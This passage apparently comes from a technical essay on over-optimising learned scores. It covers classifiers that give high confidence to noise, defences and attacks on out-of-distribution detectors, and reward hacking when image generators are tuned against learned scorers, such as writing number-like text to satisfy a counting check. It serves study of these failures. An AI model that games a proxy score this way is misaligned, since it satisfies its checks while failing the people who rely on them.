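Another approach keeps the original classes and trains the network to divide its probability evenly among them when the image is noise. Hein and colleagues proposed two versions. The simpler one, confidence-enhancing data augmentation or CEDA, adds a second term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_k \log p(k \mid z)\right]$$

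Here $L(x_i, y_i)$ is the cross-entropy on a training photograph and its label, and $z$ is a random noise image. The second term is the logarithm of the network's confidence in its top class when shown the noise. With ten classes, it is −0.11 when the confidence is 0.9 and falls to its minimum of −2.30 when every class gets 0.1. Half of the images in each training step were noise. To make the noise more like photographs, Hein and colleagues scrambled the pixels of training images or generated pixels at random, then blurred the result and stretched its contrast.

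This lowers the confidence at the noise images that training happens to draw, but leaves a great many images near them that it never visits. The second version, adversarial confidence-enhancing training or ACET, therefore looks for the worst image in the neighbourhood of each one:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_k \log p(k \mid u)\right]$$

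The inner search can change each pixel of $z$ by up to $\varepsilon = 0.3$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It follows the gradient towards higher confidence for 40 steps. Training then lowers the confidence at the image $u$ where the search ended, so this is adversarial training on noise instead of photographs.

Hein and colleagues tested the finished networks by running the search again for 200 steps. The table gives the mean confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

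| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Blurred noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

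CEDA's confidence on random noise was 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes, so a test with noise alone would have given it a perfect result. The search raised its confidence to 0.985. ACET's confidence stayed low under the same search, and it lost no accuracy. Its error rate on normal photographs was 8.44 per cent, compared with 8.87 for ordinary training. ACET also lowered the confidence on adversarial examples, although its training had included none. CEDA was enough on MNIST, where the worst-case confidence was 0.102, but not on any of the three colour datasets.

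The test search was longer than the one in training, but it started from the same kind of noise and had to stay within the same distance of 0.3. Hein and colleagues did not test an unrestricted search, such as evolution, or one that starts from a black canvas. Their scaling experiment gives some evidence about other images, because scaling up noise and cutting it back to the valid range leaves mostly white images. On CIFAR-100, 99.8 per cent of these images scored above 95 per cent after ordinary training, and none did after ACET. The typical scaling factor was 9.9 for both networks, so the images were similar and the comparison is fair.

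On SVHN, half of the cut-back images still scored above 95 per cent after ACET. On CIFAR-10 only 3.4 per cent did, but the typical factor had risen from 8.1 to 45.3. A factor that large leaves an almost blank white image, so part of the improvement may come from the images rather than the network.

### Why near misses are harder than noise

Confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.764 after both ordinary training and ACET. CIFAR-100 has no pictures labelled with the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but it includes wolves, which look like dogs, and pickup trucks, which look like trucks. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are similar in structure to the familiar ones.

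Noise differs from every photograph in the same obvious ways. Its neighbouring pixels are related differently, and it has no outlines or surfaces. A network can therefore satisfy the extra term in the loss by testing only whether an image looks like a photograph, and a photograph of a wolf passes that test.

The network would need a feature that separates wolves from dogs to give low confidence on wolves and high confidence on dogs. Training on CIFAR-10 does not reward learning one, because the choice among the ten classes never depends on it. Without such a feature, lowering the confidence on wolves would also lower it on dogs that look like wolves, which raises the cross-entropy loss. The two halves of the objective therefore conflict for images that closely resemble a training class, but not for noise.

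No feature can distinguish some unfamiliar images from the ones a classifier is trained to recognize. A handwritten "O" can be identical to a zero, so a classifier that rejected one would have to reject the other. When Hein and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on handwritten letters, ACET lowered the mean confidence only from 0.821 to 0.752, whereas on pictures of clothing the mean fell from 0.654 to 0.239.

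### Training on real outliers

A network can learn more useful distinctions if the foreign images in its training set are photographs. Outlier exposure trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on a large collection of miscellaneous pictures. Engineers can instead put these pictures in a "none" class. Both methods help with ordinary foreign images, but neither guarantees low confidence far from the data. If the "none" logit, like the other logits, is linear in the network's last features, the logit of any class can rise fastest along a given ray.

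Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the formula for the extra class to remove this weakness. If $G(x)$ is the list of activations in the second-to-last layer, an ordinary class $c$ and the extra class have the logits

$$z_c = w_c \cdot G(x) + b_c, \qquad z_{\text{extra}} = w_{\text{extra}} \cdot G(x)^2 + b_{\text{extra}}$$

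The square applies to each activation separately, and all the weights in $w_{\text{extra}}$ must be positive. Suppose that at distance $s$ along some ray, the logit for "dog" is $0.3s$ and the extra logit is $0.01s^2$. At $s = 10$ the logits are 3 and 1, so "dog" is more probable. At $s = 30$ both are 9. At $s = 100$ they are 30 and 100, and the probability of "dog" is almost zero.

Rashid and colleagues prove that the confidence in an ordinary class cannot approach 1 along any ray, whatever kind of network computes $G$. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class eventually gets the highest score in almost every direction, under the same mild assumption about identical rows that Hein's team made.

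They compared several methods by the false positive rate at 95 per cent, the usual measure in this field. The table gives this rate, which is the percentage of foreign images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones, so lower is better. The far-away images are random values multiplied by 10,000. The figures for foreign images are averages over six test sets.

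| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, foreign images | CIFAR-100, far away | CIFAR-100, foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0 | 51.1 | 100.0 | 77.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 11.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary "none" class | 20.0 | 5.7 | 20.0 | 27.5 |
| Extra class with squares | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.9 |

The 20.0 for the ordinary "none" class is an average over five runs with a standard error of 20.0, as would happen if four runs worked perfectly and one failed completely. The squares made this reliable but made little difference on ordinary foreign images. The two kinds of extra class did about equally well on those images, so the good results there are probably due mostly to the real outliers in the training set. The averages also make every method look somewhat better than it is, because two of the six test sets are noise and a third consists of small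 pictures of clothing.

Rashid and colleagues mention a concern that an extra class for unfamiliar images may also take probability away from familiar objects in damaged photographs, because these can resemble outliers. In their test on increasingly distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, calibration suffered most with ordinary training and next most with the ordinary "none" class, while outlier exposure did best.

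Like the theorem, the guarantee concerns inputs far outside the valid range, and no image has pixel values in the thousands. Rashid and colleagues did not search for high-confidence images within that range, and the formula does not obviously prevent such a search from succeeding. One activation of 10 with a weight of one adds 10 to a logit, and its square is 100. A hundred activations of 0.1 with the same weight also add 10, but their squares sum to only 1. A search that combined many weak features, as searches for adversarial examples tend to do, could therefore raise the logit for "dog" without raising the extra logit much.

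### Averaging several networks

Using an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks, did not stop the search either. Nguyen and colleagues still found images with a mean probability of 90 per cent or more across three networks for 231 of the thousand classes.

This failure is stronger than it may seem, because each of the 231 images fooled all three networks with at least 70 per cent confidence. If the mean of three probabilities is at least 0.9, they add up to at least 2.7, and since none can exceed 1, the lowest must be at least 0.7. But two of the three networks were AlexNet and its close variant CaffeNet, so the ensemble was less varied than it could have been. The test is also from 2014. An ensemble that combined convolutional networks with transformers might be harder to fool, and one could use the lowest probability instead of the mean, so that a single low probability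 would be enough to reject an image.

### Detectors that run next to the classifier

Many engineers prefer to leave a trained classifier alone and compute a second number that indicates whether an image belongs to any known class. The simplest detector reuses the confidence itself and rejects images below a threshold. Others use the logits before softmax, including the quantity $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$ that softmax discards. A third family measures how far an image's activations $h$ lie from those of the training images, often with the Mahalanobis distance

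$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary. With a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. A value of 7 is suspicious if the class has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but normal if the standard deviation is 4.

The hardest recent test, from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), uses photographs that are mislabelled in ImageNet itself. In an earlier project, researchers had re-examined all 50,000 validation photographs and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes. Two annotators checked each of these using a reverse image search, a description by GPT-5.4 and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined when they disagreed. They kept 655 photographs that clearly show something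 outside the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers trained or adapted on ImageNet, each with 21 detectors. When the threshold accepted 95 per cent of normal photographs, the best combination, DINOv3 with a version of the Mahalanobis distance, still accepted 64.4 per cent of the foreign ones. The best detector for ResNet-50 accepted 80.2 per cent. They also tested models that match images with text. Some of these had a long list of extra words for things outside the thousand classes, which an image could match instead. Every combination, including those with text, accepted at least 51 per cent of the foreign photographs.

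These photographs are extreme near misses by design. People had already accepted each one as an example of an ImageNet class, and more than half show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or a related species. The annotators could not settle on an answer for 980 of the 2,597 candidates. ImageNet's makers collected the training photographs in the same way, so those probably contain similar mistakes, and a network that accepts the barb as an electric ray may have learned to do so from its training labels. On NINCO, an older collection of photographs from outside ImageNet's classes, the best detector for one leading classifier had a false positive rate 3.8 times lower than on the new benchmark. We can therefore learn little from the new benchmark about how detectors handle static, which most would presumably reject if nobody had optimised it.

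Detectors also have to withstand a search, because an attacker can include the second number in the target. Instead of maximising only the confidence, the search would maximise

$$\log p(c \mid x) + \mu \min\bigl(0,\; S(x) - \tau\bigr)$$

where $S(x)$ is the detector's score, $\tau$ is the threshold for accepting an image, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for falling short of it. The detector's score is a learned proxy too, here for familiarity, and it can be over-optimised in the same way.

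Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe even the leading detectors as highly susceptible to such attacks. A small change to an image can make a detector accept it when it is foreign or reject it when it is familiar. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also cites evidence that attacks on both kinds of image sharply reduce detection accuracy.

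Stoica and colleagues propose a defence that makes many noisy copies of an image and scores each one. It takes the median score $m$ and the median absolute deviation $d$, which measures how much the scores vary. The final score is

$$\min(S_{95}, m) + \max(0,\, m - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

where $S_{95}$ is the level that 95 per cent of familiar images exceed and $\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus for stable scores. Suppose $S_{95}$ is 0.6, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and an image has a median of 0.9. If its scores vary by 0.05, the result is 1.5. If they vary by 0.3, it is only 1.0. The idea is that scores change little around a familiar image, whereas an unfamiliar one may owe its high score to an accident that a little noise destroys. Images with a median below $S_{95}$ get no bonus, because some very strange images have scores that are stable but low.

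Under attack, the method beat earlier ones by up to 40 points in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one. Adding more noise gave more protection but made the detector less accurate on unattacked images. The attacks in these tests followed the gradient and changed the image only slightly. Stoica and colleagues argue that the method is inherently resistant to gradient-based attacks because it doesn't use gradients. Neither the tests nor this argument covers the one-pixel search, which needs no gradients and can change the image by any amount.

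Other researchers build in the resistance during training. *HALO* (2025) argues that adversarial training for classification is not enough, using a small example with two classes in the middle of a plane and outliers in two of the corners. A network could in principle classify the members and detect the outliers correctly, even under attack, but the example suggests that it must train on attacked outliers as well as attacked members to do so. *RODEO* (2025) generates outliers for this purpose and reports much better detection than earlier methods under several strong attacks. ACET follows the same principle, with noise as the outliers. Training on attacked outliers seems the most promising approach, because training then includes a version of the search that the network will face. But the protection is only known to cover the kinds of image and sizes of change tested.

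### Models of which images are probable

Classifiers may be confident about absurd images partly because they have no estimate of $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a model of $p(x)$ could be used to identify fooling images as improbable and discount the classifier's confidence in them. They could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of the time did not work well on such large images.

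Some deep generative models estimate the probability density of an image, but their estimates can be badly wrong. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, a 2018 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues, found that such models can give high densities to images unlike those they were trained on. Hein and colleagues decided against using these models partly because of that finding.

Even a correct density can mislead. Suppose a model describes the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image as independent bell curves around the average image. For a typical image from this model, the squared distances from the average, measured in standard deviations, add up to about 3,072, so its density is lower than the average image's by a factor of $e^{1536}$. The average image has the highest density, yet it is a blur with nothing recognisable in it. A detector that accepted every image above some density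 would accept this blur, and a search for high density would lead to it.

Other measures of familiarity have similar weaknesses. An autoencoder compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and engineers often assume that it will rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Salehi and colleagues report that this is not always true, and shifting a familiar image by a single pixel can produce a large error.

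One can also model the density of a network's activations instead of an image's pixels. Rashid and colleagues tested a method that fits a mixture of bell curves to the second-to-last layer. It rejected all the far-away images, as expected, because bell curves fall off with distance. It accepted 38.0 per cent of ordinary foreign images for CIFAR-10 and 66.0 per cent for CIFAR-100, which is much worse than an extra class trained on real outliers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the mixture was fitted without any outliers.

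A generative classifier replaces the discriminative network with an image generator, which it uses to estimate $p(x \mid c)$ for every class. It weights each estimate by how common the class is and picks the class with the highest result. The weighted estimates add up to $p(x)$. Bayes' rule divides by this sum, so a classifier that reports only the resulting probabilities discards $p(x)$ and can still call static "99.9 per cent teapot". Rejecting the static requires keeping $p(x)$ and relying on it, which brings back the problem that Nalisnick's team found.

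Generative classifiers seem to rely less on shortcuts. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that they have significant advantages on photographs that differ from the training data in realistic ways. But it also says that they currently need an impractical amount of computation, especially those based on diffusion models. With a thousand classes, a generative classifier has to evaluate the image under each label, while an ordinary network needs only one pass.

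Generative classifiers do not have a consistent advantage. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) compared several generative classifiers and found that they did better than ResNets on ImageNet-A. But the makers of ImageNet-A chose its photographs because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, so ResNets start at a disadvantage. On other altered datasets, the paper's own classifier, which is based on an autoregressive image generator, had no noticeable advantage. A diffusion-based classifier beat all but one of the discriminative networks on sketches, while two other generative classifiers did not. The paper concludes that the benefit probably comes from learning to remove noise, not from the generative approach itself.

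If so, a method that needs less computation might capture part of it. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains only a small classifier on the fixed features of a finished diffusion model. The result withstood adversarial examples to a meaningful degree with little extra computation, though less well than the best networks with full adversarial training. All of these comparisons measure how often a classifier names a real object correctly, so they do not settle whether starting from a black canvas and raising a generative classifier's score would produce a picture of a dog or another set of dots.

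## What happens when an image generator is trained against a learned scorer?

Researchers usually search for high-scoring images to find out how a classifier works or fails, but engineers maximise learned scores to make text-to-image generators produce pictures that people prefer. A generator first learns from many captioned pictures. Engineers then tune it to get higher ratings from a learned image scorer, a model that rates images for appeal or for how well they match a text. The scorer is a proxy for human judgement, and tuning can over-optimise it. Many papers call the result reward hacking, a term that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats as closely related to over-optimisation.

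### What the scorers measure

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the common scorers into three groups. The first group predicts which pictures people prefer. PickScore and HPS, for example, are versions of CLIP trained further on people's preferences. The second group uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are in the picture. The third uses vision-language models, which answer questions about the picture or rate it directly.

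None of these learned scorers matches human judgement closely. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) generated 50 pictures for each of 550 prompts and asked three people whether each picture fitted its prompt. Given one good and one bad picture for the same varied prompt, CLIP rated the good one higher about 67 per cent of the time and PickScore 75 per cent. On prompts that asked for a number of objects, such as "three deer", the rates were 60 per cent for CLIP and 73 per cent for PickScore.

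### One round of training

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model that made each picture in 50 steps. One round of their method works like this:

1. The generator makes 256 images for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". At each step it draws a slightly less noisy version of the image at random from a bell curve, and the program records the result.
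2. The scorer gives each finished image a number.
3. The program subtracts the average score for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the advantage $A$, which is positive for better-than-average images.
4. For every recorded step, the program calculates which change to the weights would make that step more probable, and multiplies the change by the advantage.
5. It adjusts the weights slightly, discards the images and starts again with the updated generator.

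If $c$ is the prompt and $x_t$ the image with $t$ steps still to go, each image changes the weights by

$$\eta\, A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$$

Suppose four images for the same prompt score 5, 6, 6 and 7. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the update makes the steps that led to the last image more likely and those that led to the first less likely.

This procedure uses only the scorer's output. DRaFT, from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), instead backpropagates the scorer's gradient through the generator. Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis that gradient methods over-optimise more easily because they use the gradient directly.

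### Measuring over-optimisation

The trained score normally rises whether or not the pictures improve. To detect over-optimisation, researchers compare it with an independent judgement as the generator moves away from its starting point. They usually measure that distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

where $p_0$ is the original generator and $p_\theta$ the tuned one. It is zero if the two are identical, and 1 if the tuned generator makes each of its images about 2.7 times as probable as the original did.

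The method comes from a study of language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a "gold" scorer with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy scorers on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, optimised language models against the proxies, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

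They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, the gold score followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly further optimisation counteracts that gain. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ and returns to zero at $d = 4$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.72$ and returns to zero at $d = 7.39$.

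Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy scorers and more training data both allowed higher gold scores, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits language models tuned directly on preferences, without a separate scorer.

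The gold scorer is still a model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that its scores may correlate with the proxies' scores in a way that human judgements would not. Research on images often has the same weakness, because the second score usually comes from another learned scorer.

### Cartoon animals and written numbers

Black and colleagues first tuned the generator on the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear function of CLIP embeddings fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The generator's realistic pictures of animals turned into artistic drawings. The predictor had probably learned to reward this style, since the highest-rated pictures in its training data were mostly artworks. Whether the change is over-optimisation depends on whether the user wanted a photograph.

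Black and colleagues then used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to describe each picture, and a second program to compare the description with the prompt. The original generator had never managed "a dolphin riding a bike", but after tuning, its pictures matched such prompts much better. They also became more like cartoons. The researchers suggest this happened because drawings of animals doing human activities are more common than photographs of them, or because LLaVA recognises cartoons more easily.

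The same set-up failed when the prompts asked for a specific number of animals. The generator learned to write text resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA read the text as the number, much as CLIP gives high scores to pictures of the right words.

In another experiment, they trained on ImageReward, a preference scorer, and checked the results with the aesthetics predictor. Within 25,000 scored images, or about a hundred rounds, the aesthetics score dropped for one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park". Black and colleagues consider this over-optimisation neither severe nor unreasonably fast. The wolves prompt was the only one that asked for more than one of the same animal, which fits the weakness at counting that Kim and colleagues measured, though a single prompt is limited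 evidence.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a similar pattern over longer training. The trained score and PickScore, the independent check, rose together at first, but PickScore later levelled off or even fell. The generator sometimes added people the prompt had not mentioned, because the scorer tended to rate pictures with people higher. The images also drifted towards an anime style when the prompt did not specify a realistic one.

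### Pictures that all look alike

A tuned generator can also lose variety. The DRaFT paper shows a generator that collapsed to one kind of high-scoring image, and attributes this to flaws in the scorer. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues instead that maximising the expected score makes collapse unavoidable, even with a good scorer.

Suppose people like two pictures almost equally, and a perfect scorer gives them 8.0 and 7.9. A generator that produces each half of the time has an average score of 7.95. It can raise the average to 8.0 only by never producing the second picture. This loss of variety occurs even with a perfect scorer because the objective does not reward variety.

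We therefore cannot tell from the score whether variety has disappeared. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) compares two tuning methods at similar scores. One still produced varied pictures that matched their prompts, while the other's pictures had lost much of their variety and meaning.

### High task scores, poor pictures

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest numbers. It tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model closely related to diffusion models. The method generates 24 images per prompt and calculates each image's advantage within that group. Separate versions were trained for three tasks, with and without a penalty on the KL divergence from the original generator.

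For the first task, GenEval, an object detector checks whether the image matches a prompt such as "a photo of four giraffes". If it finds three giraffes, the image gets 0.75 for the count. The second task rewards correctly written text, and the third uses PickScore. Liu and colleagues then used two other scorers, DeQA and ImageReward, to measure the quality of images generated for unrelated prompts. DeQA checks for distortions and damaged textures. Higher scores are better for both.

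| Training task | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | none | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text), 21.72 (PickScore) | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Written text | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Written text | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

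The generator did learn to count better. The version with the penalty was trained on prompts for two to four objects, yet its accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 13 to 48 per cent. But without the penalty, training on GenEval badly damaged the pictures in ways the detector did not measure.

When the generator was trained against PickScore without the penalty, its pictures converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results. The quality scores still did not fall, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the scorers that produced them overlap with PickScore.

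### Flaws that the scorers miss

Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, a model that builds an image piece by piece, on several scorers. Training on HPS made colours unrealistically strong, and most measurements began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on an object detector or a vision-language model that checks the match with the prompt led to simpler scenes with the object in the middle. All the set-ups also produced structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

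The researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures to test whether scorers detect such errors. Both pictures in each pair were for the same prompt, but only one had visible flaws.

| Scorer | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
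| Object detector (Grounding DINO) | 46 | 143 | 13 |

The object detector was usually right when it scored the two pictures differently, but it gave both the same score in 143 pairs. DeQA did about as well as chance, so the good DeQA results in the previous table don't rule out extra limbs. An independent scorer can miss over-optimisation if it fails to detect the same flaws as the scorer used in training.

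Tuning may have improved the pictures overall despite these flaws. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls a scorer hackable if maximising it can leave the generator worse than before by the true standard. After Janus-Pro was trained on HPS, its realism rating on the WISE benchmark rose from 0.36 to 0.45. Its ratings for consistency with the prompt and for aesthetics rose too, though these gains are evidence of improvement only as far as the ratings can be trusted.

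### Staying close to the original generator

The most common remedy subtracts a penalty for distance, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\,r(x)\,] - \lambda D$$

where $r(x)$ is the scorer's rating. The best possible generator under this objective produces images with probability

$$p^*(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

This is the trade-off that Zhou and colleagues proposed for visualising features, with the original generator in place of the distribution of natural images. The penalty preserves some variety. If the original generator made two pictures scoring 8.0 and 7.9 equally often, the tuned one would make the first 2.7 times as often as the second at $\lambda = 0.1$, but about 22,000 times as often at $\lambda = 0.01$. As in the earlier example with static, a large scoring error can outweigh the penalty. If the scorer overrates a picture by 3 points, the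 picture's frequency relative to others rises by a factor of $e^{30}$ at $\lambda = 0.1$.

The penalty slows training and, as He and colleagues point out, discourages good pictures that the original generator rarely made. These drawbacks can be small if engineers choose $\lambda$ well. When *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a newer generator, FLUX2-klein, on several scorers at once, a moderate penalty reduced early over-optimisation without lowering any of the final scores.

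Early stopping is simpler. Black and colleagues looked through the saved versions of each generator and picked the last one before the pictures deteriorated. This takes human effort and gives up any improvement that longer training would have brought.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was no better than early stopping. It allowed a higher proxy score at the same distance, but the gold score depended only on the distance. Liu and colleagues report that the two are not equivalent for image generators, because training with the penalty eventually reached the same task score with much better pictures. The results may be compatible, since a higher proxy score at the same distance did not raise the gold score in Gao's experiments, whereas on GenEval it means more pictures with the right number of giraffes, which is part of what people want. Gao and colleagues caution that their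 result may be sensitive to the training settings.

He et al. try to reduce this drawback by penalising only the roughly 10 per cent of images whose scores look least trustworthy. They measure an image's uncertainty as the share of other images in the batch that it beats on the trained scorer, minus its average share on two other scorers. For example, if the trained scorer rates written text, an image that beats 95 per cent of the batch on that scorer but only 20 and 30 per cent on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.70. They also periodically replace the reference generator with a recent copy of the tuned one. They report less over-optimisation without slower learning.

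This method can catch only errors on which the scorers disagree. The two extra scorers are ImageReward and the LAION predictor, and the LAION predictor preferred the flawed picture in most of Hong's pairs. Updating the reference also lets the generator gradually move far from where it started.

### Improving the scorer

Using several scorers at once helps if they have different weaknesses. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with the object detector made progress steadier, but colours remained too strong and structural errors persisted. They then built another scorer by refining the instructions for a vision-language model, using about 200 example images. It rated the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the realism rating on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetics rating from 0.61 to 0.55. This remedy needs few example images, but someone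 has to discover each kind of flaw before building a scorer for it.

Kim and colleagues adjust a score by how confident the scorer seems to be. They have a language model write prompts that are similar to the original but have a different meaning, and apply softmax to the scores that an image gets for all of them:

$$\frac{e^{r(c_0, x)/\tau}}{e^{r(c_0, x)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{r(c_j, x)/\tau}}$$

Here $r(c, x)$ is the score of image $x$ for prompt $c$, $c_0$ is the original prompt, and $\tau$ is a temperature. If a picture scores equally high for "two dogs" and "three dogs", and no other prompt comes close, the result is about 0.5, however high the original score was. This penalises pictures that score fairly well on every prompt, but not a picture that scores high for the wrong reason on only the original prompt.

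The scorer's agreement with people, measured as the chance that it ranks a good picture above a bad one, depends on the choice of alternative prompts. Agreement fell from 0.764 to 0.641 with random prompts and rose to 0.780 with suitable ones. It reached 0.822 when the researchers also combined scorers and subtracted a penalty for disagreement. In a separate test, people preferred pictures from generators tuned on the adjusted scores twice as often as pictures from generators tuned on the usual scores. The method requires more computation because the scorer has to evaluate every picture against each alternative prompt.

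Another approach is to make the scorer less sensitive to small changes, as adversarial training does for classifiers. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) tunes a generator with gradients from such a scorer, to keep the score from rising when the images don't visibly improve.

All of these scorers stay fixed while the generator changes. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if one collected new human judgements and retrained the scorer in $k$ rounds. Under simplifying assumptions, the gold score at distance $d$ rises by

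$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With the earlier values for reinforcement learning, four rounds would add 1.88 to the score at the point where a single round peaks at 1.36. The formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, and each round requires new human labels.

Adversarial scorers avoid that expense by learning alongside the generator. *AdaNAT* (2024) proposed this to keep the generator from overfitting to a fixed scorer. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), which also trains its scorer against the generator, reports benchmark scores comparable to Flow-GRPO's but notes that optimising PickScore still tended to reduce image quality. Training two networks against each other also adds computation, and the generator's target changes as the scorer learns.

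The largest test so far concerns Data-regularized Diffusion RL, which uses data to restrain the generator. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that the test used more than a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations, and concludes that such regularisation is critical in large-scale training. Human evaluations are especially valuable here because other learned scorers can make the same errors that tuning exploits.

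### Failures that look like pictures

Most fooling images are easy to spot, because a person sees static or coloured dots in an image the classifier labels a dog. A tuned generator's failures often look like normal pictures, such as a drawing instead of a photograph or a street scene with an unrequested passer-by. The generator acts as an image prior, as it did when Nguyen's team searched inside one. Reinforcement learning also limits the failures, because it can reinforce only what the generator already produces. A black square with coloured dots might score highly, but training couldn't make such images more common unless the generator had already drawn one.

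However, tuning changes the generator's weights, which can weaken the prior. Black and colleagues showed this using a picture's JPEG file size as the score, which involves no learned model. Noise is hard to compress, and after enough training the generator produced noise with no recognisable content. In a less extreme case from He and colleagues, a generator trained to write legible text produced shop fronts with the right name but with visual noise and blurred backgrounds.

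Loss of variety is even harder to notice, because each picture can look fine on its own. Someone who saw only one picture from the generator trained on PickScore without a penalty would have no reason to suspect a problem. The lack of variety would become obvious only after they saw several more.

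## What do these cases show about proxy objectives in general?

Static that a classifier labels with near certainty and a picture that spells out a number instead of showing it both come from raising a learned score too far. But the two scores failed for different reasons, and those reasons affect how much we can learn from image failures about other proxies, such as a score for helpful answers or good plans.

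### Four ways for a proxy to fail

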